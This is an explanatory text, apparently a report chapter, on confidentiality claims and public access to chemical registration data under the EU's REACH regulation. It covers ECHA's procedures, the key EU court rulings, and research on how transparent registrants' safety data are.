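The databases for the third step include eChemPortal and chemical safety databases in Germany, France, Japan and the United States. The manual does not list a patent register, although a company may well have disclosed a new molecule's structure in a patent. In that case, the confidentiality claim ought to fail, but ECHA could miss the patent if it searched only the listed databases.

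ECHA first reviews the claim and tells the company about any weakness that would probably lead to rejection. If Example Corporation had written only that the name was a trade secret, ECHA would ask for an explanation of the commercial interest and the harm. The company has one chance to resubmit its dossier with better reasons. ECHA then makes its final assessment, during which staff may contact the company informally to clarify a point. If a required element is still missing, ECHA rejects the claim.

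ECHA assesses every such claim in registration dossiers, but it has checked the safety data for compliance in fewer than a quarter of them. One reason may be that assessing a page of commercial reasoning takes much less work than assessing a set of toxicity studies.

ECHA withholds the flagged item while it assesses the claim. The manual sets no deadline for the first decision and describes no stage at which outsiders can comment, so even a weak claim delays publication. Pending claims used to delay whole dossiers. In March 2014, ECHA (2014) reported that it had published all the dossiers for the 2013 registration deadline except a limited number with claims still under assessment. ECHA now publishes the dossier without the flagged item.

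### What counts for and against each kind of item

The manual lists factors that ECHA considers for each kind of item.

| Item | In favour of confidentiality | Against confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Purity and impurities | The company, especially a small one, works in an innovative niche and disclosure would threaten its survival | Many registrations have a similar purity |
| Tonnage band | There are few competitors, or the band is narrow, such as 1 to 10 tonnes | The joint submission has many members |
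| Study summary | The study was expensive relative to the company's turnover, publication would clearly conflict with intellectual property rights, or the summary adds little to the result | The study is already published, a company submitted it for registration at least twelve years ago, readers need the summary to interpret the result, or the company proposes a new test for the same effect |
| Uses | All registrants claim the same uses, or the use is in research | The use is already on ECHA's website, or the description is general |
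| Company name | The company has appointed a representative for data sharing, or does not supply the substance directly | The company supplies it directly through a simple supply chain |
| Registration number | Distributors leave out the last four digits on safety data sheets | The full number appears on safety data sheets throughout the supply chain |
| Exposure scenarios and similar information | Not everyone in the supply chain has the information | Everyone in the supply chain has it, and it reveals no business secrets |
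| Trade name | The market is so small that readers could identify the company's customers | Trade names are usually public |
| IUPAC name | The company works in a threatened niche, or uses the substance for research | The company proposes a new test on which ECHA must consult the public |

Several of these factors concern what a competitor could work out. Suppose two companies supply a substance, and ECHA publishes a total tonnage band of 1 to 10 tonnes. A company that supplies 6 tonnes then knows that its only rival supplies less than 4. If there were twenty suppliers, or the band were 100 to 1,000 tonnes, the company would learn very little from the same subtraction.

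ECHA once planned to include confidential tonnages in a joint submission's published total if there were at least four registrants, according to *A ray of sunlight up ahead*, which Tracy wrote in 2012 for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. ECHA reasoned that nobody could work out one company's tonnage from such a total. The current manual has no such rule, and ECHA now leaves confidential tonnages out. The earlier plan would have given the public a more accurate total and protected individual companies almost as well.

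The list of factors against confidentiality is longest for study summaries. One factor is that the summary was submitted at least twelve years ago. After that time, the data-sharing rules let other companies use it to register without the owner's permission, so the owner has less to lose from publication. Summaries submitted for the first registration deadline, in 2010, reached that age in 2022, and those for the 2013 deadline in 2025.

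Unlike the other factors, the importance of the summary for understanding the result concerns readers' needs rather than the company's interests. The only test in Article 119 is commercial harm, and none of the five steps requires ECHA to weigh that harm against the public's need for information, but this factor allows it to do so to some extent. The factor should favour publication, for example, when the summary contains a read-across argument.

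Proposals for new tests count against some confidentiality claims. Before a company tests on vertebrate animals, ECHA asks the public whether anyone already has the data, and people can answer only if they know which substance is involved. The manual gives this factor more weight for older substances, on which outsiders are likely to have data, than for new ones such as Example Corporation's.

### Rejection, review and the courts

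If ECHA rejects all or part of a claim, the company has two months to request a review. It sends a web form or a letter to the Executive Director, with its grounds and any supporting information. ECHA must decide within two months of receiving the request. ECHA does not publish the item during either period, so a company that uses its full two months can keep the item offline for about four months after the rejection, even if the review fails.

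ECHA conducts the review internally. A company that still disagrees can bring an action before the EU's General Court, which can annul the decision, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but cannot overturn decisions. Under the manual, secrecy is guaranteed only until the review ends. A court action does not automatically suspend the challenged decision under the EU treaties, so the company would have to ask the court for an interim order to stop publication during the case.

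Few companies even request a review. According to its 2016 report, ECHA received only three requests between 2011 and early 2016, although it had rejected a significant number of claims. Companies may have accepted that their claims were weak, or decided that keeping the item confidential was not worth more effort. The low number does not show that ECHA's decisions were right, since only companies can request this review. An outsider who thinks ECHA accepted a bad claim must use another route, such as an access-to-documents request.

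### How long an accepted claim lasts

If ECHA accepts Example Corporation's claim, the name stays confidential for six years from the date the company received its registration number, however long the assessment takes. If the company received its number on 1 March 2026 and ECHA took a year to accept the claim, the claim would still expire on 1 March 2032. ECHA would then publish the name.

The limit applies only to names of hazardous substances outside the transitional scheme. If companies use a hazardous substance only in research or as an intermediate, its name can stay confidential indefinitely. ECHA may reopen such a claim if it later finds signs that the company wrongly described the substance as an intermediate. Making a polymer from the substance does not count as intermediate use for this purpose.

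All other claims last indefinitely unless the company asked for an end date. This is hard to reconcile with the factors ECHA considers when it first assesses a claim. ECHA may accept a claim on a tonnage band because there are only two suppliers, but the claim does not lapse if ten more enter the market. Likewise, a claim ECHA accepted in 2011 for a study summary can continue after the study has passed the twelve-year mark, although the study's age would count against the same claim today. The manual describes no routine review of old claims.

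ECHA can also publish a name early if it appears in the dossier of another registrant that has not claimed it as confidential. The same can happen if two companies have valid claims with different end dates. If one registered in 2021 and the other in 2024, the first claim expires in 2027, and ECHA can then publish the name even though the second claim runs until 2030. ECHA does not warn the second company.

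If a study summary in a joint submission appears only in the lead registrant's dossier, only the lead registrant needs to claim it as confidential. A name appears in every member's dossier, so each member has to make its own claim.

The website normally shows where a company has claimed confidentiality, but ECHA makes an exception for uses, because a notice that a company had hidden a use would reveal that the use existed. The list of uses on the website may therefore be incomplete.

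### How many companies make claims, and how many succeed

By spring 2012 ECHA had received 1,750 claims and more than 27,000 dossiers, or between six and seven claims for every hundred dossiers. It had assessed more than half of the claims, accepting about half of those and rejecting the rest, according to figures that Tracy quotes from the trade publication Chemical Watch. Several hundred claims were still waiting for a decision, and the items they covered stayed offline in the meantime. Tracy suggested that the fee might partly explain why there were so few claims, but noted that it had not prevented invalid ones.

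By January 2016, there were about 2,300 confidentiality claims for nearly 50,000 dossiers. ECHA described this as about 4%, although the rounded figures give closer to 5%. One dossier can contain several claims, so the share of dossiers with any claim may be lower.

Companies claimed confidentiality most often for the substance's name, followed by safety data sheet information and the tonnage band. Study summaries came fourth, ahead of trade names and purity. This order fits the fees and the commercial stakes. The fee for keeping a name confidential is low, and publishing the name can reveal a whole product. Study summaries carry a high fee, and other companies generally cannot use a published summary for registration in the EU without permission.

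Confidentiality claims on safety data sheet information rose substantially after ECHA began publishing registrants' names in 2012. Even so, companies had claimed confidentiality for their names in only about 1% of dossiers (600 of more than 50,000). Most companies evidently did not think secrecy was worth the fee and the page of reasons needed to request it.

ECHA accepted a much larger share of confidentiality claims in 2016 than in 2012. It typically accepted 75% of claims at the first assessment and asked for more information on the other 25%. About two in five of those succeeded after the companies improved their reasons, which brought the overall acceptance rate to 85%. ECHA rejected the remaining 15% or the companies withdrew them. ECHA rejected claims mainly because the information was already public or the justification was inadequate.

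The 2016 report does not explain why the acceptance rate rose from about half to 85%. Companies may have learned to write better justifications or stopped making hopeless claims. The mix of items also changed, because claims on company names became much more common after 2012. ECHA may also have become more lenient, which the totals alone cannot rule out. A breakdown by item would help, since an 85% acceptance rate for trade names would matter much less to outside scientists than the same rate for study summaries.

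Newer acceptance rates are hard to find. *ECHA publishes 2024 annual work report*, by the consultancy CIRS Group, reports that ECHA concluded 241 confidentiality assessments in 2024 but does not separate accepted claims from rejected ones. ECHA received 13,470 new and updated dossiers that year, so claims still appear to be uncommon. The 85% figure dates from before the 2018 deadline, when ECHA expected many small companies to register for the first time, and may no longer hold.

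## What can outsiders obtain by asking ECHA or going to court?

Under Regulation 1049/2001, outsiders can request documents that ECHA leaves off its website. If ECHA refuses, they can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. In the leading case on REACH data, the General Court's *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015), two campaign groups had asked who made some of the most hazardous chemicals on the market and in what quantities. They largely got the names but not the exact quantities.

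### How a request works

A requester does not have to give a reason. The right belongs to EU citizens and to people and organisations resident or registered in the EU, although ECHA may also answer others.

ECHA has 15 working days to release the document or explain its refusal. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the requester can ask it to reconsider by filing a "confirmatory application". ECHA then has another 15 working days, plus 15 more if the request is exceptionally large. If it still does not answer, its silence legally counts as a refusal, which the requester can challenge in court.

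Many of the documents come from companies, and ECHA must consult the company concerned before deciding whether to release one, unless the answer is obvious. ECHA's own rules, described in a European Ombudsman (2013) decision on one such consultation, give the company at least five working days to reply. The company's opinion does not bind ECHA, but if ECHA wants to release the document against the company's wishes, it must tell the company ten working days in advance, which leaves time for legal action.

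Consultation slows large requests. In a request posted on the website AskTheEU, Augustin (2025) asked for every export notification since January 2020 for the chemical 1,3-dichloropropene and mixtures containing it. Companies must file these notifications under a separate EU law before they export certain hazardous chemicals. ECHA proposed a video call to clarify the request and said its deadline would not start to run until she had clarified it.

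ECHA found about 380 notifications from 14 companies. It had already released information from 89 of these notifications to earlier requesters, and offered to send Augustin that information within the month. It estimated that the remaining 290 or so would take six months. It also asked Augustin to drop the importers' names from the request, because it could not extract them from its database automatically and because they might reveal confidential supply links. A large request can therefore take much longer than the statutory 15 days, but the wait can be much shorter for documents that someone else has already requested.

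### When ECHA may refuse

The most important ground for refusal is in Article 4(2) of Regulation 1049/2001. An EU body must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The courts interpret this exception strictly, so ECHA normally has to explain how releasing a particular document would actually harm the company. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

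This test is harder to meet than the one for keeping information off the website, where Article 119 of REACH requires only that publication be "potentially harmful". In principle, a company could therefore win its confidentiality claim and still lose when someone requests the same item. But the EU General Court left open whether Article 119 is a complete set of rules for the items it lists, so it is uncertain how well such a request would work.

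For four kinds of information, Article 118(2) of REACH spares ECHA the explanation. Disclosure of these normally counts as harmful to the company's commercial interests:

- details of the full composition of a mixture;
- the precise use, function or application of a substance or mixture, including its precise use as an intermediate;
- the precise tonnage of a substance or mixture that a company manufactures or places on the market;
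- links between a manufacturer or importer and its distributors or downstream users (the firms that use the substance in their own work).

This presumption allows ECHA to refuse a request for hundreds of exact tonnages without considering each figure separately. The requester can still try to rebut it by showing that a particular figure is not sensitive, perhaps because the company has already published it, or that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing it.

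### The Aarhus rule on emissions

If the requested information "relates to emissions into the environment", the law treats the public interest in releasing it as overriding. ECHA must then release the information even if it is a trade secret, without weighing the company's interests against the public's. The main exception is for investigations, such as those into possible breaches of EU law. The rule comes from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information, which the EU applies to its own bodies through Regulation 1367/2006.

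The regulation also has a much wider category, "environmental information", which includes information about substances likely to affect air, water, soil or living things. ECHA can refuse to disclose environmental information on commercial grounds.

Suppose a factory makes 5,000 tonnes of a solvent a year and discharges two tonnes of it into a river. The discharge figure is plainly information on emissions, so the company cannot keep it secret. The production figure may well be environmental information, but it is much less clear that it relates to emissions. The campaign groups' lawsuit against ECHA depended partly on this question.

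### The request for 356 substances

The International Chemical Secretariat (ChemSec), a Swedish organisation, publishes a "Substitute it Now" list of chemicals it wants industry to replace. On 1 December 2010, the day after the first REACH registration deadline, ChemSec asked ECHA about 356 substances, which came from that list according to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice rules on access to documents*. By ChemSec's count, 311 of them could cause cancer or genetic mutations, or harm reproduction, 17 were very persistent and built up in living things, and 28 were of equivalent concern.

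ChemSec wanted the names and contact details of the manufacturers and importers. It also wanted the precise tonnage of each substance or, if ECHA would not give that, the total tonnage bands.

ECHA refused on 22 December. It argued that names could reveal supply links and that the mere fact of registration was valuable market information. It relied on the presumption in Article 118(2) to withhold precise tonnages. It did not yet have total tonnage bands, and most of the substances were not registered.

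ClientEarth joined ChemSec in a confirmatory application in January 2011. ECHA refused again on 4 March, adding that it was reviewing its policy on publishing names and that releasing them early would undermine the review and cause an extraordinary amount of work. It did attach a table of the tonnage bands in individual dossiers. Its staff had compiled the table by hand, and ECHA would not guarantee its accuracy.

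On 21 December 2010, the day before ECHA's first refusal, the European Commission's legal service advised that ECHA had a duty to publish registrants' names because they appear in the safety data sheet. ECHA's executive director decided on 3 May 2011 to start publishing the names. ClientEarth and ChemSec did not sue until 6 May, so the lawsuit did not cause the decision, but their request may have contributed to it, since they had made the same legal argument in January.

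The change took another year and a half to carry out. According to the judgment, ECHA published total tonnage bands in June 2012 and corrected an error in its description of the method in July. It began publishing names on 28 November 2012, after changing its computer system and giving companies a chance to claim confidentiality.

By 23 April 2014, ECHA had named 6,611 companies that had registered the substances in question, while 95 registrants had asked it to withhold their identity. Those 95 were 1.4% of the total, close to the share of all REACH dossiers with such claims. The court wrote, rather ambiguously, that for 55 of the substances "all the company names and addresses are not available". If this means that the website showed no name at all for them, a small number of claims had hidden every supplier of at least one substance in seven.

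The court gave its judgment on 23 September 2015, more than four years after the groups sued.

| What ChemSec asked for | ECHA's main reasons for refusing | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names could reveal supply links; policy under review | No ruling on names already online; refusal annulled for the rest |
| Precise tonnages | Article 118(2) presumes harm | Refusal upheld |
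| Total tonnage bands | ECHA did not have them | Refusal upheld |

### Why the groups won on names

The groups had nothing left to gain from a ruling on names already on the website, so the court considered only those not public on 23 April 2014. It rejected both of ECHA's reasons for withholding them.

Article 119 requires ECHA to publish registrants' names unless it accepts a confidentiality claim. The EU General Court held that ECHA could not withhold those names under a general presumption in Article 118, because Article 119 is more specific and makes publication the rule. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a registrant's name reveals its customers.

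ECHA's other reason for withholding the list was its policy review. Regulation 1049/2001 allows an EU body to withhold a document if disclosure would seriously undermine a decision it has yet to take. But releasing a list of names would not have revealed how ECHA was reaching its decision or stopped it from choosing a publication policy. The court also rejected the workload argument, because this exception protects decision-making, not staff time.

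The court annulled ECHA's refusal of March 2011 because the reasons were inadequate, but it did not order ECHA to release the remaining names. ECHA had to take a new decision. By then the 95 registrants had asked for confidentiality individually, so ECHA could probably have refused again wherever it had accepted a claim. The ruling matters mainly because ECHA can no longer treat registrants' identities as confidential by default.

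### Why they lost on precise tonnages

Article 118(2) lists precise tonnage, so the court did not require ECHA to show how each figure would harm each company. ECHA had explained that competitors could use the figures to work out market shares. The groups had objected that this did not prove harm for each of the 356 substances, but had offered nothing specific to rebut the presumption of harm.

They also argued that the public interest in disclosure was overriding. They said hundreds of thousands of tonnes of highly toxic substances were on the EU market, where workers handled them and manufacturers put them in consumer products. If citizens knew the quantities, they could press harder for safer alternatives.

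The court agreed that access to environmental information plays an essential role in a democracy, but held that a requester has to point to particular circumstances that make disclosure especially pressing. The groups had also not explained why the public needed precise figures when REACH already provides for publication of the total tonnage band.

This is hard for requesters, who may need the figure to show why it matters. A group that suspects a sharp rise in the use of a carcinogen cannot easily prove it without the tonnages. The court's point about the bands is reasonable, but ECHA leaves confidential tonnages out of the calculation, so the published band can be much too low. A request about one substance, with evidence that its published band was misleading, would probably have a better chance than one covering 356 substances.

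### Why a request cannot enforce the duty to publish

The groups seem to have had a strong argument about the total tonnage bands. Article 119 required ECHA to publish the bands, so ECHA should have had them.

The court disagreed. The right of access covers only existing documents that ECHA holds. In March 2011 ECHA had not settled on a method for adding up the tonnages, so the totals did not exist. REACH does not link the duty to publish information online to the right to request documents. An access request therefore cannot force ECHA to create data, even data that the law requires it to publish.

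If ECHA were late in publishing study summaries, an outsider could still request them, because companies have already submitted them to ECHA. An outsider could not use an access request to obtain totals and other figures that ECHA has to calculate, but could complain to the Ombudsman about the delay.

### Is selling a chemical an emission?

The groups also argued that ECHA must automatically disclose precise tonnages. They said that any substance on the market inevitably comes into contact with people and the environment, so the quantity sold is information on emissions.

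The EU General Court rejected this too. It reasoned that an emission is a release that affects, or is likely to affect, elements of the environment such as air, water or soil, so contact with people is not enough. The release must also be "real or actual and not merely potential". Making or selling a substance creates only a risk of release. Some substances, such as intermediates, never reach the environment if companies use them as intended.

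Fourteen months later, the Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, took a wider view in two pesticide cases. In C-673/13 P, Greenpeace Netherlands and the Pesticide Action Network wanted documents from the Commission on the approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In C-442/14, a Dutch bee-protection association had asked the Dutch pesticide authority for 84 documents, and Bayer opposed the authority's decision to release 35 of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016) sets out the main points of both judgments:

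- Emissions include releases that are foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use, as well as actual ones.
- They can come from the use of a product, such as spraying a field, and not only from factories and power stations.
- Information on emissions includes data that allow the public to check whether the authority assessed the emissions correctly, and data on their medium-term and long-term effects on the environment.
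- It does not include data on purely hypothetical emissions, such as tests at doses well above the authorised maximum.

The Court of Justice also set a limit. In 2013 the General Court had ruled for the groups in the glyphosate case on the basis that information need only relate "in a sufficiently direct manner" to emissions. Von Holleben (2013), in *Judgment of the General Court of the EU on Access to Information*, warned that this reading would force the disclosure of trade secrets throughout chemicals law, including those protected by Article 118(2). The German chemical industry association supported the article's English translation. The Court of Justice set the judgment aside because even a direct link to emissions is not enough, and it sent the case back to the General Court.

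After these rulings, the General Court's statement in the ClientEarth case that a release must be actual is no longer good law, because foreseeable releases also count. Its conclusion that a sale is not in itself an emission is better supported. In *Bayer CropScience SA-NV, Stichting De Bijenstichting v College*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that putting a product on the market does not generally mean that it will end up in the environment. The court treated pesticides differently because their normal use releases them.

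Many REACH chemicals fall between a pesticide and an intermediate in a sealed reactor. If a solvent is sold only for spray paint, almost every tonne evaporates into the air in normal use. The Court of Justice has held that the quantity of a foreseeable emission is information on emissions, so a requester would have a good argument for disclosing that tonnage. The argument would be weaker for a solvent that companies also use in closed systems, because the total sold would be a poor guide to how much escapes. None of these judgments settles the question for ordinary industrial chemicals.

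### Pesticide ingredients and study reports

The General Court has since applied the wider definition to the ingredients of a pesticide. In December 2022, three members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, for the list of co-formulants in the fungicide Captan 80 WG. Co-formulants are the ingredients added to the active substance. The manufacturer had submitted the list when it applied to renew the EU's approval of the active substance, captan. EFSA decided to release the list, and the manufacturer sued.

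In *Arysta Lifescience v EFSA*, the manufacturer argued that the list of ingredients described only a "representative" product, submitted to show that captan could be used safely, and not necessarily one that farmers would spray. The EU General Court dismissed the action in June 2025. Captan 80 WG was already on sale, and the two lists of ingredients were the same apart from an outdated reference number for one ingredient. Farmers release the co-formulants along with the captan when they use the product, so the list was information on actual emissions. EFSA therefore did not have to consider the manufacturer's commercial interests.

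The result might have been different for a product not yet on the market. The court distinguished the case from its 2018 glyphosate ruling, which concerned documents from that substance's first EU approval.

The Arysta ruling matters for REACH because the full composition of a mixture is one of the four items in Article 118(2). That article presumes only that disclosure would harm commercial interests, which the emissions rule overrides. If ECHA held the recipe of a cleaning spray already on sale, a requester could make much the same argument as the politicians made about the fungicide.

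The emissions rule can also cover study reports. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber)* (2019) concerned EFSA's decision to give only partial access to twelve studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer. The court found that the studies were information on emissions because people were already using glyphosate, and it annulled the partial refusal.

An outsider would find it hard to repeat this success with a REACH chemical, because EFSA had the glyphosate studies in its files and ECHA seldom holds study reports.

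### When companies sue to stop disclosure

Companies also sue to stop ECHA from releasing information about them. Deza, a Czech chemical company, had applied for authorisation, the permission needed to keep using certain very hazardous substances. ECHA decided to give a third party access to documents containing information from the application, and Deza challenged the decision. The General Court dismissed the action in January 2017.

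It held that not everything about a company and its business relations deserves protection, because otherwise the public's right of access would mean very little. To qualify, a document must contain information that could seriously harm the company if it became public, such as its business strategy, commercial relations or particular expertise.

The EU General Court relied on the same principle in *AQ v ECHA* (2025). AQ is the court's pseudonym for a company that makes two weedkiller ingredients, ethalfluralin and trifluralin, only for export because the EU does not allow their use in pesticides. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, asked ECHA for information from eight export notifications. The company objected to ECHA releasing its name and address because it feared a public outcry.

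ECHA decided in September 2023 to release them anyway. It found the company's fears vague and hypothetical, and pointed out that the company advertised the two substances on its own website. The company replied that only a niche audience visited the site.

The court dismissed the company's action in September 2025. An exporter's name is not one of the four items in Article 118(2), and Public Eye had not asked for the importers' names, which could have revealed supply links. The company had not explained how disclosure by ECHA would do more damage than its own website.

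The court accepted that damage to a company's reputation can harm its commercial interests, but the damage must come from the information itself, not from what the requester might do with it. The company had complained that an earlier Public Eye article was inaccurate and had jeopardised its financing. Drawing on earlier cases about medicines, the court held that neither the requester's identity nor its plans can justify a refusal, since the right of access would be worthless if fear of biased coverage were enough.

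The court also refused to consider the company's evidence about the article, because ECHA had not seen that evidence before making its decision. The company protested that ECHA had consulted it in August, when most Italian firms are closed, but ECHA had already given it extra time. A company that expects a disclosure to harm it therefore has to submit its evidence during the consultation, which may last only a few weeks.

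A company can delay publication even if it loses in court. ECHA withheld the name while the company sought an interim order, which the courts finally refused in July 2024, ten months after ECHA's decision. ECHA did not agree to wait for the final judgment, which came fourteen months later.

Some companies want to know who has requested information about them. ECHA told AQ that the requester was Public Eye. Two steelmakers, ArcelorMittal and Thyssenkrupp, went to the General Court to find out who had requested information on a registrant. The court closed the case in 2018 without ruling on the merits, because ECHA had withdrawn its refusal to identify the requester.

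### Where a result ends and a summary begins

The Ombudsman has examined how ECHA distinguishes a study's summary from its result, which affects what ECHA must publish. Companies can claim confidentiality for the summary but not for the result. REACH defines only the summary, so ECHA had to decide how to distinguish the two.

The complaint came from a company in Germany that had registered a substance in January 2010. In May, during a public consultation on avoiding unnecessary animal tests, someone asked ECHA for the company's data on the substance. The company objected that competitors with later registration deadlines could take advantage of its work. ECHA released only the information that Article 119 makes public in all cases. The company then complained that the released information included parts of its study summaries.

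ECHA explained its method to the Ombudsman. It had inferred from the legal definitions that a result must be narrower than a summary, and must leave out the study's objectives, methods and conclusions. It had then gone through the more than 6,200 fields in which companies report their studies and sorted them into three groups:

| ECHA's decision | Fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the result, always public | 2,502 | 40% |
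| Part of the summary, public unless ECHA accepts a claim | 1,738 | 28% |
| Outside Article 119 | 1,966 | 32% |

ECHA had considered whether a field held a number or a long description, whether companies could predict how ECHA would treat the field (for instance, because its title contained the word "result") and what readers needed in order to understand the numbers. It had also consulted industry, campaign groups, trade unions and the EU institutions.

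In December 2013 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that ECHA had to publish results whatever the company thought, that its way of separating them from summaries was reasonable, and that the cost-sharing rules already dealt with the company's worry about competitors. But she criticised ECHA's communication with the company and reminded the agency to allow the full five working days for comments, because the company had lost one to a public holiday.

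By then the dispute no longer mattered much in practice. When the company updated its dossier in April 2011, it did not claim confidentiality for the study summaries, so ECHA's website showed more information than the company had complained about.

The Ombudsman noted that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the boundary between results and summaries. Her decision means only that ECHA's classification was one reasonable reading of REACH. If a court read "result" more broadly, to include the number of animals or the purity of the test material, companies could no longer keep those details confidential in any dossier.

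## What have researchers learned from the published data?

Some researchers have closely read a few dozen of ECHA's published dossiers to see whether an outsider can check a company's safety assessment, and mostly they could not. Others have copied thousands of dossiers into databases to compare animal tests and train models that predict toxicity. They had more success, although missing names and references limited their conclusions, and ECHA had concerns about them republishing the data.

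### From a rat study to a safe level

*Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* (Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2016) examined whether a reader could follow registrants' reasoning for 60 substances from what ECHA's website showed on 1 September 2015. It covered repeated-dose studies, such as the 28-day rat study in the solvent example, and the derived no-effect levels that registrants calculated. It did not check whether the toxicology was right.

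The team took 51 of its substances from a list that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment had sorted into three groups by data availability, with 17 from each group. It added nine well-studied substances that were facing restrictions or authorisation. The sample therefore covers good and bad dossiers but does not represent REACH as a whole.

| What a reader needs | What the website showed |
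|---|---|
| The source of each study | Missing or incomplete for 328 of 523 citations (63%) |
| The reason for omitting a study | A broad category for all 62 omissions, an explanation for two |
| The dose at which the calculation starts | A value for 64 of 297 safe levels (22%) |
| The overall assessment factor | 221 of 297 (74%) |
| The individual factors, with reasons | 72 of 297 (24%) |
| The safe level itself | 294 of 297 (99%) |

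Most of the untraceable citations (284 of 328) were to study reports and other company data, whose authors and titles ECHA withholds. Key studies, on which a registrant relies most, were the hardest to trace. Excluding DEHP, a plasticiser with an unusually large public literature, the team could not identify the source of 118 of 147 key studies (80%).

The website listed study summaries and safe levels but did not show which study each level came from. Sometimes the team could work backwards. In the solvent example, a reader could multiply the level of 0.167 milligrams by the overall factor of 300 to get 50, then look for a study with that result. This would not identify the study if two studies had the same result, or if the registrant had first converted a swallowed dose into an inhaled one.

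Registrants caused some of the gaps. Three substances had no hazard conclusions, although the law required them. Another three had two sets of conclusions, which sometimes disagreed about the same kind of exposure, with no explanation on the website. ECHA's filter caused other gaps by removing whole fields in case they contained something confidential, whether or not the company had requested confidentiality. Readers often could not tell whether the registrant or the filter had caused a gap.

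In June 2016 ECHA began publishing the registrant's overview of each type of hazard, starting with new and updated dossiers. The overviews should make the link between a study and a safe level easier to find than it was in 2015, but they do not help readers identify unpublished studies.

The missing explanations were mostly in the chemical safety reports, so the team asked ECHA for those too. Its first request, in September 2014, covered nine substances, and ECHA could not process it within the legal time limit. The team cut the request to five substances, for which ECHA found 28 reports averaging 100 pages each. It then narrowed the request to the five reports by lead registrants, which arrived after 57 working days.

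ECHA had blacked out author names for unpublished studies in all five reports, the substance's composition in four and tonnages in two. It had also removed the discussion of some study results from one report. The reports still contained reasoning that was missing from the website and that someone at ECHA had evidently judged fit to release. Ingre-Khans and colleagues therefore suggested that registrants submit a non-confidential version of the safety report, which ECHA could put online. One of the team, Christina Rudén, was a member of ECHA's management board at the time. In the comment article *Chemical safety data is still hard to access*, Ingre-Khans wrote that ECHA needed to improve its website, but that better access to the safety reports would require a change in the rules.

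### How companies grade their own studies

Registrants also rate the reliability of each study they submit. ECHA recommends the Klimisch method, which has four categories: reliable without restriction, reliable with restriction, not reliable, and not assignable (usually because the evaluator has too little information). *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data* (Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2018), a second paper on the same 60 substances, examined 349 of these ratings and registrants' reasons for them.

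| Registrant's rating | Company study reports | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable without restriction | 100 (47%) | 7 (5%) |
| Reliable with restriction | 87 (40%) | 80 (60%) |
| Not reliable | 5 (2%) | 30 (22%) |
| Not assignable | 23 (11%) | 17 (13%) |

Of the seven publications with the top rating, six were probably industry studies that had also appeared in a journal, and one was academic research.

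The rating affects the outcome. Registrants used 78% of the top-rated studies as key studies, but only 27% of those in the second category.

For 105 of the 107 top ratings, the registrant's reasons included compliance with a standard test guideline or with good laboratory practice, a set of rules on procedures and record-keeping. For 70 of them, that was the only reason. Following a guideline makes a study easier to repeat, but the laboratory can still design it badly or misread the results. One registrant acknowledged that a study's no-effect dose was questionable even though the study had met both standards. Another put a study in the second category because it predated good laboratory practice, although an audit had found nothing wrong with it.

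Registrants explicitly linked their reasons to the rating in only 43 of the 349 cases. They mentioned possible or minor flaws in nine studies rated "without restriction", but said what the flaws were in only one.

Academic papers often leave out details that a regulator needs, so some deserve a lower rating, which explains part of the gap between company reports and publications. DEHP also accounted for 21 of the 35 "not reliable" ratings, so the choices in one dossier strongly affect that total. But some registrants marked a study as unreliable only because it was reported in too little detail. Ingre-Khans and colleagues argue that such a study belongs in the fourth category, since the experiment may have been sound and its authors might supply the missing details.

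Outside scrutiny is difficult because registrants give most weight to company reports, which the public cannot read, and less to published journal articles.

### Copying the website into a database

Until 2014 anyone who wanted to compare dossiers had to open them one by one. That December a team led from Johns Hopkins University wrote a program that visited each dossier on ECHA's website and saved its contents. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting database, which held 816,048 study documents on those substances. Much of the content was prose, so the program also had to turn phrases such as "5 males and females" into numbers.

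Registrants also rated their own studies generously in this larger dataset. They put 84% of about 540,000 rated studies in the top two reliability categories, compared with 79% in the sample of 60 substances.

The team could extract hazard classifications for 6,186 substances. About 20% carried the warning for allergic skin reactions and 18% the warning for serious eye damage. For cancer, 342 substances (5.5%) had the stronger of the two warnings, while registrants had entered "data lacking" for 3,373, more than half. REACH calls for a cancer study only in certain cases at the highest tonnages, so these gaps are not necessarily breaches. But because of them, the absence of a cancer warning is usually weak evidence that a substance does not cause cancer.

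Much of the evidence is also old. A companion paper, *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016), counted 13,832 oral toxicity studies on 8,568 substances. Three-quarters of the studies followed a test guideline that the OECD has since retired.

Counting data gaps by computer can overstate them. The program found no key animal experiment on skin allergy for 5,551 substances. When the team checked six of those dossiers by hand, three relied on data from a similar chemical, one gave a reason for skipping the test, and two simply had no key study. Anyone who treated all 5,551 as missing data would have wrongly accused many companies.

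The format of the data hindered the research as much as confidentiality did. The team could not extract classifications for the other 3,615 substances because companies had entered them inconsistently or the program could not interpret the text. Substances made in large quantities were also over-represented, because the registration deadline for those made in smaller quantities had not yet passed.

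### Do animal tests agree with each other?

Companies had often tested the same chemical several times, and the database let researchers compare the results. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* (Hartung, 2019), a review by the senior member of the Johns Hopkins team, reports that two chemicals had more than 90 entries each for the rabbit eye test. The team compared repeat results for six common tests, with 350 to 700 chemicals per test.

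Six animal tests account for more than half of all the animals used in European safety testing. When one of these tests had found a chemical toxic, a repeat found it toxic again only 69% of the time on average. The balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the success rates for toxic and harmless chemicals, was 81%, which implies that harmless results were repeated about 93% of the time. The low rate for toxic chemicals is a serious concern because regulators rely on these tests.

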